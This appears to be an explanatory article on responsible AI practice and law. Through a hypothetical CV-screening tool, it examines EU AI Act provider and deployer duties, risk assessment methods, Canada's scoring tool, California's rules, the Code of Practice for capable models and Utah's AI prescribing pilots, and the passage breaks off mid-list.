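# Responsible AI in practice: risk assessments, the division of responsibility between developers and deployers, and transparency duties

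## Providers, deployers and the three duties asked of them

"Responsible AI" is a loose name for the policies, checks and paperwork that organisations use to try to prevent their AI systems from harming people, and to make sure someone is accountable when they do. Companies and researchers began many of these practices voluntarily, and governments have since written many of them into law. The rules vary widely, but organisations that build or use AI have three basic duties: to assess the risks, to settle who is responsible for what, and to tell others what they need to know.

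All this is complicated because the same company rarely builds a system, runs it and bears the consequences of its mistakes.

### One hiring tool, four parties

Suppose a software vendor sells a tool that scores CVs against a job description and ranks the applicants. Rather than training its own language model, the vendor pays another company for access to a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. The vendor has added scoring instructions and an interface for recruiters. An employer buys the tool and uses it on several hundred job applicants.

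The vendor is the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces that article of the EU's AI Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for money or free. An employer that hired a contractor to build the same tool, then put it into service under its own name, would also be a provider, even though it didn't write the code.

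The employer in the example is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. People using AI privately are not deployers. The company behind the language model is the upstream supplier, because another firm has built its model into a product. The Act doesn't use the term "upstream supplier". Under the Act, this company is a "provider" as well, but of a general-purpose model rather than a hiring tool. US laws usually use "developer" where the EU uses "provider".

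The remaining party in the hiring example is the applicant, the "affected person" to whom the output applies. Article 3 contains 70 definitions, including two that lawmakers added in 2026. It does not define "affected person", though the phrase appears in the definition of AI literacy. The Act names six kinds of operator in all, including importers, distributors and other intermediaries that the hiring example does not need. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps how operators change roles and pass information along.

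| Party | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model company (upstream supplier) | The training data; results on general tests | The model, its updates and its terms of use |
| Vendor (provider) | The scoring instructions; the CVs it tested on; failures it has found | The design, the stated purpose and the instructions for use |
| Employer (deployer) | The job, the people who apply, what recruiters do with the scores | Whether to use the tool at all, the cut-off score, who reviews rejections |
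| Applicant (affected person) | Their own CV and the outcome | The contents of the CV |

Suppose the tool marks down CVs with gaps, and so marks down women who took time off to raise children. The model company has never seen a hiring decision. The vendor might have caught the problem if its test CVs had included gaps. The employer sees a ranked list that looks reasonable, and the applicant sees only a rejection. Each party could act sensibly on what it knows, and the fault would still remain.

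### How the duties depend on one another

Article 3 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In the hiring example, no single party can estimate both. The vendor can measure how often the tool misjudges a CV, but how much harm those errors do depends on how the employer uses the tool. A recruiter who reads every application will catch errors that an automatic cut-off would turn into rejections. A risk assessment, the structured process of working out what could go wrong and what to do about it, therefore needs facts from more than one organisation.

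A deployer cannot assess what a provider does not disclose. If the vendor withholds its test results and forbids the employer to run tests, the employer has little to put in an assessment form. The vendor depends on the model company in the same way. The vendor also needs information from employers, because it will learn how the tool treats real applicants only if they report back. Disclosure helps little if nobody has done the assessment. If a provider never tested how the tool handles career gaps, the employer will not learn about this even if the provider shares everything it has.

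Dividing responsibility is supposed to stop each side from assuming that the other has done the work. The Act divides responsibility partly through contracts. Article 25, as amended in 2026 and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they give the model away.

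### From voluntary practice to law

In 2019 a group of researchers, most of them at Google, proposed that every trained model should come with a "model card", a short document on what the model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. This disclosure practice was voluntary. In the same year Canada's federal government introduced its Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that government departments must complete before they automate a decision.

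The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed in January 2023 with a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001, published at the end of that year, is an international standard for how an organisation should manage its AI work, including who inside it is responsible for what. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets the standard, but the certificate covers how the company manages its AI work and does not show that a particular hiring tool is fair.

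The EU AI Act brought all three duties into one binding law, backed by fines. The Commission proposed it in 2021 and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### The Act's risk tiers

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Most of the Act's requirements apply to the next level, high-risk systems, and include duties on risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties. For example, people should know when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act adds almost no requirements for minimal-risk systems. The levels can overlap, so the chatbot duty also applies to high-risk systems that chat with people.

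A system can become high-risk in two ways. It can serve as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or its use can be listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*. The list covers eight areas, from biometrics to the courts. Its employment entry covers the CV-screening tool because it includes systems meant to "analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates".

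Article 6(3), however, lets a provider treat a system used in a listed area as exempt if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples. *Employment Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, shows that at least some of these come from guidelines that the Commission has so far issued only in draft. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because the scores are a primary input to their decision. A tool that merely organises CVs into a searchable database is exempt, and so is one that schedules interviews. A program that helps a candidate improve their own CV falls outside the category altogether. These distinctions seem right, but a small change can blur them. A searchable database with a "best match" button, for example,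 starts to look like a ranking tool.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, explains that the law regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A company that provides such a model therefore has duties whether or not anybody uses it for hiring.

### The calendar

The duties start at different times. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the 2026 amendment.

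| Date | What starts to apply | Effect on the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the first eight bans | Vendor and employer must take steps on their staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | The model company must document its model and inform firms that build on it |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application | A chatbot that interviews applicants must make clear that it is a machine |
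| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators on the market before August 2026 | Little or none |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses | The main duties of vendor and employer |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products | None |

Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

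As a result, in December 2026 the Act already places substantial duties on the model company, which is furthest from the applicant, but very few on the vendor and the employer, who decide how the tool treats applicants. Data protection and discrimination law still bind them, but the Act's duty to tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in the decision will not apply to them until the end of 2027.

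### The 2026 delay and the case against it

The rules for listed uses were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, and Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) named CV analysis first among the affected uses. Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on a text in May 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. It delayed the rules for listed uses by sixteen months and those for regulated products by twelve.

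Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that the standards and national authorities needed for compliance were not ready. Providers that follow the EU's harmonised technical standards are legally presumed to comply, but those standards were late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament briefing. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, after the delay had become law. Governments had until August 2025 to designate national authorities, but when the Future of Privacy Forum took stock around the time of the amendment, only a handful had notified the Commission of a contact point. The lawmakers argued that starting anyway would raise costs without good reason. Banks, whose credit scoring is also a listed use, welcomed the delay, according to *EU banks welcome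 high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026).

Critics were not persuaded, and the campaign group Liberties pointed out that by August 2026 companies would have known the requirements for more than two years. That is a fair reply to firms that had done nothing, but less so to firms that had prepared and could not find out which tests would satisfy a regulator. Following a standard is optional, though, so a vendor could have documented its tool and tested it for bias without one, at greater expense and with less certainty. The lack of standards is a good argument for lenient enforcement in the first year, but less clearly one for having no duties at all.

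The EU's two data protection bodies supported simpler procedures but insisted that these must not lower the protection of fundamental rights, according to IDPC's *EDPB and EDPS support streamlining AI Act implementation* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that they were also concerned about the postponement, given how fast AI is changing. Nine civil society groups go further in a joint analysis presented in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*. They object that employers and public services already use the affected AI systems on people, that the Commission made no proper impact assessment of the change, and that companies will now treat the period before any new law applies as a second chance to weaken it.

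The most practical objection is that a high-risk system that reaches the market before its deadline stays outside the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly. European Union lawmakers clarified that if the vendor lawfully sells a single copy of its tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) *AI Omnibus* (2026), from ECNL, a centre for non-profit law, predicts that providers will rush non-compliant systems to market. Nobody has measured this yet, but the incentive is clear. Its strength will depend on what counts as a significant change. If replacing the underlying language model counts, a vendor in this fast-moving business could not keep the exemption for long without selling an outdated product.

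Despite pressure from parts of industry, lawmakers kept the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must carry out before first use. They also refused to abolish the public registration of systems whose providers claim the Article 6(3) exemption. But as ECNL observes, the entry no longer has to include the justification for the claim, so outsiders can hardly check it. Authorities can still ask for the provider's full reasoning.

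### Evidence from before the deadline

The high-risk duties do not take effect until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how they work. Colorado passed a comparable law but has since replaced it. The available evidence comes from older and narrower rules, voluntary practice and the courts, and it relates to several different questions.

Economic and ethical theory can suggest which party ought to carry a duty, based on what each one knows and can change. Researchers have to use interviews and surveys to learn what staff do with an assessment, though people tend to describe their own conduct favourably. New York City's hiring law provides firmer evidence because it requires employers to publish bias audits of tools much like the one in the example, so outsiders can count how many did. Published model cards and government registers show what organisations are willing to disclose, but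 not whether it is accurate or complete. Only controlled experiments can isolate whether a notice or a human reviewer changes a decision. Lawsuits, enforcement actions and incident reports provide evidence of who is held responsible for harm, at least in the cases that come to light.

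## How an AI risk assessment is carried out

Published methods for assessing an AI system overlap a good deal, although no law or standard prescribes a single one. An organisation lists its AI systems and selects those that need assessing. For each of these, it describes the purpose and setting, works out who could be harmed and how, and rates each harm for likelihood and severity. It then tests the system, adds safeguards and decides whether it can accept the risk that remains, known as the residual risk. Someone with the authority to do so approves the result, and the organisation monitors the system afterwards.

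The 2023 NIST framework sorts this work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Its main contribution is guidance on organising the work around an assessment, such as deciding who keeps the inventory of AI systems and who can stop a project. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments, which centre on the people a system affects rather than the organisation's own losses. Microsoft's 2022 *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* is the most concrete of these documents because it is a form that product teams fill in.

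### The steps, applied to the hiring tool

The employer's inventory should also list AI systems other than the CV-screening tool. The employer may discover that its careers website has a chatbot, or that a routine update added a "candidate insights" feature to its personnel software. For each system, the employer records the supplier, the purpose and the member of staff responsible for it.

Classification then determines how much effort each entry gets. Under Microsoft's template, a team must flag a system for extra review if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. These criteria clearly cover a tool that selects people for interviews, but probably not a meeting scheduler.

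Assessors need a specific description of the system's purpose and context to identify where it could cause harm. "Helps recruiters to prioritise applications" could describe the tool in any company. "Ranks about 400 applicants per vacancy; recruiters read the top 100 and the rest receive an automatic rejection" shows that most applicants are rejected without a recruiter reading their application. Microsoft's template requires a separate entry for each intended use, and another for uses that the system does not support.

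To identify affected people and harms, the employer should look beyond the average applicant. ISO/IEC 42005 covers effects on individuals, groups and society, benefits as well as harms, and foreseeable misuse. Here the groups might include parents returning to work, people with foreign qualifications, and disabled applicants with unusual career paths. Talking to some of these people would help, because the recruiters may never have thought about career gaps. A foreseeable misuse would be a manager running existing staff through the tool to choose whom to make redundant.

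A hypothetical example shows how rating and testing work together. Suppose the employer fills 40 vacancies a year, and each attracts 60 applicants with a career gap, 20 of whom would pass the cut-off if the tool ignored gaps. The vendor takes CVs that pass, inserts a two-year gap, changes nothing else and scores them again. If 15% now fail, about three people per vacancy, or 120 a year, lose their chance of an interview because of the gap.

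Many organisations would score the likelihood and severity of this harm out of five. They might give likelihood a 5, since the harm occurs at nearly every vacancy, and severity a 3, then multiply them to get 15 out of 25. The inputs are only ranks, and a severity of 4 is not twice as bad as a severity of 2, so the product is not a real measurement. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that such scoring grids can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. The employer would do better to keep "120 people a year" in the file next to the score.

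One possible safeguard is to delete all dates from the CVs, which would remove the gaps but also the evidence of experience. The employer could also lower the cut-off, or have recruiters read the rejected CVs that contain a gap. Alternatively, the vendor could rewrite the scoring instructions. If a repeat of the test then showed 4% failing rather than 15%, about 32 people a year would still lose out.

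Technical testing can't settle whether that is acceptable. Recruiters working without the tool may also penalise gaps in a CV, so a fair comparison needs their error rate too, and discrimination law may forbid the practice however few people it affects. The NIST framework leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance for risk, but it makes the decision to go ahead an explicit step and recommends that organisations document the residual risk to buyers and users.

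Microsoft's template ends with the mitigations and a sign-off. The person who signs off on the CV tool should be able to refuse, which suggests the head of personnel rather than the project manager, who promised to launch in March. Microsoft's internal standard also requires teams to update the assessment every year and whenever they add a new use. The employer could monitor how often applicants with gaps in their CVs pass, and compare selection rates between demographic groups, as New York's bias audits do. The employer should also test the tool again if its underlying language model changes, because the 4% figure applies only to the old model.

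### Classification under the EU's draft guidelines

Under the EU AI Act, a system's classification determines whether most of the legal duties apply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, interpret the Act's two routes into the high-risk category and give examples for each. The Act originally required them by February 2026. Consultation closed on 23 June, and the guidelines are still a draft. The final version will not be strictly binding, though regulators are likely to follow it.

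Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the draft guidelines would not let a vendor define by disclaimer alone. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Act Update* that regulators may infer the purpose from advertising and technical documents. A contract term forbidding high-risk uses would not be enough on its own to avoid a high-risk classification if the vendor promises in its sales brochure that the system will find the best candidates. This seems sensible, since otherwise every vendor would add the term.

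The draft also gives "recruitment or selection" a broad meaning, which covers some software that writes job descriptions as well as CV-scoring tools. Decisions about existing staff are covered only if they reach what the draft calls a "threshold of significance". According to Simon and colleagues, allocating office space and lunch times falls below this threshold, while assigning shifts based on past punctuality meets it.

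To qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption, a system that poses no significant risk must also meet one of four conditions:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished letter.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
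- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating or indexing files.

The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which are always high-risk. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, and lists performance at work among its examples. A score for how well an applicant suits a job comes very close to meeting that definition. A vendor would therefore probably lose if it argued that its scores were merely "preparatory", even if recruiters gave them little weight.

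According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market.

### The provider's assessment and the deployer's

The EU AI Act divides the assessment of a high-risk system between the provider and the deployer. Article 9 requires the provider to run a "risk management system", a continuous process that lasts as long as the product does. Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first use.

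| | Provider's risk management (Article 9) | Deployer's FRIA (Article 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Every provider of a high-risk system | Public bodies and private firms that provide public services, for all listed uses except critical infrastructure; anyone who uses AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance |
| When | Throughout the system's life | Before first use, with updates when the facts change |
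| Which risks | Known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in intended use and foreseeable misuse | Specific harms to the people and groups affected by this deployer's use |
| Required contents | Identification and evaluation of risks; testing against metrics chosen in advance; safeguards; evidence from use after sale | Process and purpose; period and frequency of use; people affected; harms; human oversight; plans for when harm occurs, including complaints |
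| Is there a test of acceptability? | Yes, the provider must judge the residual risk acceptable | No |
| Who hears about it | Authorities can demand the documentation | The deployer sends its results and a completed template to the national market surveillance authority |

Article 9 also sets an order for the safeguards. The provider should first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as that is technically feasible. It should then add controls for the risks it can't remove, and give deployers the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. If a vendor could have stopped its tool from marking down career gaps, it could not only warn employers about the problem. But the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and a vendor has little control over how an employer sets its cut-off.

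The FRIA would cover that remaining part if a city council bought the tool, but the private employer in the hiring example doesn't have to do one. The Act requires an assessment of the applicants' particular situation only when the employer is a public body or provides a public service, even though a private employer's applicants face the same ranking and the same possible mistakes. The private employer will very probably need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU data protection law already requires when automated evaluation of people leads to decisions that significantly affect them. In a DPIA, the employer describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people's rights and the safeguards.

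In 2026, lawmakers changed how the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) relates to the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 27 of the EU AI Act previously said that a FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already met some of the same obligations. Deployers may now cross-reference the DPIA in the FRIA or copy in the relevant parts. For example, a council that uses an AI tool to assess applicants and has a good DPIA need not write a new description of the same applicants and data. It must still carry out the FRIA, and the DPIA may not cover how often the council will use the tool or how a rejected applicant can complain.

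The same article has always included a more generous shortcut, which lets a deployer in similar cases rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's assessment. This saves work when a council uses the same tool for a second round of similar vacancies. It makes less sense when the assessment comes from a vendor who has never seen the council's applicants, because a separate FRIA is meant to account for the context in which the tool is used.

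Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the FRIA, or forbid the deployer to use the system if the risks look too high. A council could describe a serious risk accurately, notify the authority and proceed, although other laws might stop it. Deployers can skip the notification if the authority has allowed the system onto the market under the Act's emergency procedure, for reasons such as public security.

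The template should be a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. The Commission's AI Office must write it, but appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026. Providers also have no agreed technical criteria for deciding when a residual risk is acceptable, because all but one of the harmonised standards are still in development, according to the European Parliament briefing.

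### Canada's points system

Canada's federal government replaces much of this judgement with arithmetic. Departments' answers to its questionnaire place each system at one of four impact levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, has 65 questions that add risk points and 41 about safeguards. The risk points come from six areas:

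| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

A department adds up its risk points and divides the total by the maximum of 169. Scores up to 25% fall in Level I, 26–50% in Level II, 51–75% in Level III, and anything higher in Level IV. If the department earns at least 80% of the 77 points available for safeguards, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score.

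Take a system with 98 risk points, which is 58% of 169 and therefore Level III. The department has strong safeguards and earns 62 of the 77 points, just over the threshold of 61.6. The deduction is 15% of 98, or 14.7 points. That leaves 83.3 points, or 49.3%, and the system is now in Level II. (The deduction is 15% of the score and not 15 percentage points, which would have brought it down to 43%.)

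The change in level matters because the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the policy behind the tool, sets different requirements for each level. A human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but a Level II system may decide without direct human involvement. In this example, good marks for things like audit trails and consultation remove the requirement for a person to decide. Only systems near a boundary can change level in this way. To drop from Level III to Level II, a system needs a raw score below about 59%.

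The all-or-nothing threshold is hard to defend. A department with 61 safeguard points stays in Level III and one with 62 drops to Level II, though a single point can hardly make that much difference to the people affected. It also doesn't matter which safeguards earn the points, so a department could reach 62 through many good practices that do nothing about the system's worst risk.

Adding up the risk points causes another problem, because low scores in one area can offset high scores in another. Questions about data carry more points than questions about the impact on people. A system with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision, and zero in the other four areas, would have 60 points, or 36%, and be placed in Level II. No real system would score zero in those four areas, but the example shows that the most serious answers about impact and type of decision are not enough by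 themselves to raise a system above Level II.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that do not know the answer to a question to pick the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for safeguards, since an unknown safeguard earns no points, but incautious for risks, since an unknown risk adds as little as possible to the score. If the department with 98 points lacked the facts behind 14 of them, perhaps because a vendor would not describe its training data, its score would be 84, or 49.7%, which would place it in Level II without any safeguards. Giving unknown risks the highest score would at least encourage departments to find the missing facts.

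The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage a benefits workload give an example of a low rating. The system had a risk score of 30 on an older version of the questionnaire, and its safeguard score of 29 did not reduce that score. It was rated Level I, which requires no peer review and no notice to the people concerned. Scores from different years are hard to compare because the government keeps revising the questions and the scoring. Government staff call the tool a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

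In its favour, the tool is quick and public, and it treats every department alike. Departments must complete it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publish the final result, so outsiders can at least see which answers produced the level. The safeguards that the directive then imposes do not lower the level by themselves, and a department has to submit a new assessment to have it lowered.

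### California's balancing test

California's rules apply to private companies and don't use a points system. The California Privacy Protection Agency issued the rules, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A business covered by the state's privacy law must assess the risk before it starts certain kinds of data processing, including using automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care. Job applicants have the same protection as customers.

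The business must state its specific purpose, the data it will use, the logic of the system and what it will do with the output. It then sets out the benefits, the harms to people's privacy and the planned safeguards. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit the processing if the risks outweigh the benefits, which goes further than the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The report must name the people who approved it, including someone with a say in whether the processing goes ahead. Businesses review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change.

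Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that was already under way when the rules took effect. By 1 April 2028 they must send the regulator summary information and an executive's attestation that they completed the assessments. The full reports go to the authorities only on request, so the public will see little of them.

California's rules define automated decision technology as something that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. If a recruiter knows how to interpret the score, considers it together with other relevant information and has the power to change the outcome, the CV tool falls outside this definition. The EU's draft guidelines treat the same tool as high-risk. California's approach gives employers a reason to involve people properly, but it also lets them avoid this ground for an assessment by claiming to have done so. An assessor would want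 to know how long recruiters spend on each CV and how often they overrule the score.

### Severe risks from the most capable models

A vendor can test a CV tool on hundreds of CVs and count the mistakes, but the developer of a very capable general-purpose model has no record of past cases from which to estimate how often some of the harms that worry regulators would happen. Some of these harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, would be catastrophic.

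Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign when it came out, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

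A company that follows the chapter first writes a framework describing how it will handle severe risks. For each model, it must then consider at least four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also looks for others. It builds scenarios of how the harm could happen, collects outside evidence and tests the model. The tests have to draw out what the model can do, because a weak test would make a dangerous model look safe. The company then uses the scenarios, evidence and test results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, in numbers or in words.

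Before the company can accept a risk, it must have defined tiers for that risk, usually in terms of what the model can do. A tier for biological weapons might be "gives a novice substantial help in making a known pathogen". The company checks which tier the model has reached, leaving a safety margin for errors in testing and for improvements after release. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then assess it again. The company sends the results to the AI Office in a report on the model. In most cases outside evaluators must also test the model. One exception is when a comparable model has already proved safe.

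Capability tiers are a reasonable substitute for missing accident statistics, and setting them in advance makes it harder for a company to change them when a launch is close. But the company sets the tiers itself, and they describe what a model could do without estimating how likely anyone is to use it that way.

Commitment 8 of the Code covers who does this work inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities. A board committee typically handles risk oversight, and the executives who run research or products typically own the risks. A chief risk officer might handle support and monitoring, while internal auditors provide assurance that the process works. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Separating the roles means the executive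 who wants to release a model is not the only person to judge whether it is safe. The same separation would help the CV-screening employer.

The Commission presents the Code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but according to the European Parliament briefing, following the Code does not create the same legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models.

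### Staged safeguards in Utah's acne pilot

Up to this point, an assessor has had to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable before anyone uses the system, when the evidence is weakest. One alternative is to start with heavy supervision and relax it as results come in. Utah is trying this with an AI system from Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions for acne. To keep the possible harm small from the outset, the system treats only adults, does not cover severe acne, and chooses from preapproved topical treatments, not pills.

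Physician supervision in Utah's AI prescribing pilot loosens in three stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews the cases daily after the fact. After that, physicians check a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

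The company's own description differs in places. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, quotes the company as promising two independent physicians in the first stage, reviews "at least weekly" in the second and a monthly 10% sample in the third. Physicians will also review every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalates. To move up a stage, the system must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have caused no serious adverse events and receive the state's written approval. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

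These conditions are better than most because they are specific, the company announced them in advance, and it cannot decide on its own that it has met them. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company must follow the safety protocol in its proposal, and all parties, including the state, must sign any change. The agreement also specifies that the state is not endorsing the product.

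However, these numbers give less assurance than they seem to. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without one, it could still be 0.6%. Serious reactions to acne creams are probably much rarer than that, so a clean record would reveal little about them. The 95% target for agreement isn't very demanding either. Nolla Health says clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the pilot, and the target allows five disputed prescriptions per hundred. It matters a great deal whether those disputes are minor disagreements about strength or missed diagnoses.

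Sampling can also miss serious mistakes. Suppose that in the third stage the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five contain a serious mistake. A random 10% sample would catch at least one of the five only about 41% of the time. Patients will report a burning rash, which triggers a review whether or not the prescription was sampled. They are less likely to report that the system mistook another skin condition for acne, because they won't know.

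An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, provides an example of such evidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

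In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter that raised concerns about the safeguards and urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), is dated the following day. Utah has since added more pilots, including the acne pilot.

Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation that would define what counts as supervision, which Utah's AI office posted on 24 November. Under the draft, "meaningful review" means that a licensed clinician evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. By that definition, only the first 100 acne patients get meaningful review. Physicians who read the later cases can still find a pattern of mistakes and stop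 the system, but only after patients have received the wrong prescriptions.

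## How the law divides responsibility between providers and deployers

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must do most of the work required before a sale, while the deployer's duties concern how it uses the system afterwards. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the provider's duties in Article 16 begin with making sure the system meets all the Act's technical requirements. The deployer's duties, listed in the European Commission's *Article 26*, are lighter.

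| | Provider (Article 16) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Make the system meet the Act's requirements, from risk management to accuracy and security | Use the system according to the provider's instructions |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it |
| Data | Use suitable data for training and testing | Make sure input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the deployer controls them |
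| Proof | Carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration, add the CE mark and register the system | Public bodies must register their use and avoid unregistered systems |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging; keep any logs it controls | Keep any logs it controls for at least six months |
| Problems | Correct, withdraw or recall the system and inform the authorities | Monitor the system; suspend use if it appears to pose a risk; inform the provider and the authority |

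A conformity assessment is a formal check that a product meets the legal requirements. For a CV-screening tool, the vendor does this check itself, and no outside body has to confirm it.

Most of the deployer's duties depend on the instructions that the provider writes. If those instructions require recruiters to read every rejected CV that contains a career gap, an employer that sends automatic rejections breaks the law, even if nobody there has read the instructions. A provider therefore has some reason to write cautious instructions that few customers will follow. Article 9 limits this by requiring the provider to first remove through design the risks it reasonably can, but a regulator would have to look at how customers use the tool to notice the problem.

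A junior recruiter who can see the ranking but cannot reverse a rejection lacks the authority that human oversight requires. Applicants write their own CVs, but the employer writes the job description and decides which documents go into the tool. The employer is responsible if it feeds in CVs in a language that the vendor never tested.

Monitoring is the duty most likely to reveal the career-gap problem. If the employer notices that applicants with gaps rarely pass, and has reason to think that normal use of the tool threatens their fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and tell the vendor and the authority without undue delay. Few employers will want to do this halfway through a recruitment round. Article 26 doesn't specify what to measure or how often, which again depends on the vendor's instructions.

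### How a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can lose its lighter role. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who does one of three things takes on all the provider's duties for a high-risk system. They can put their own name on the system, substantially modify it, or give an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. (A separate rule covers safety components. A lift manufacturer, for example, becomes the provider of an AI safety component that it sells with the lift under its own name.)

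Rebranding is the simplest case. If a recruitment agency licenses the CV tool and offers it to clients under its own name, the agency becomes the provider, even though the software is unchanged. The two companies may agree by contract that the vendor will keep doing the provider's work, which makes sense because the vendor still has the test results. Article 25 mentions such contracts only for rebranding.

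A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose that the assessment covered. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a case similar to the hiring example. A retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the tool for promotions, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification. The retailer would have to do a new conformity assessment, although under the EU's general guide to product rules, companies need not repeat tests on aspects that a change does not affect.

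Smaller changes are harder to classify, and Schnurr gives four examples:

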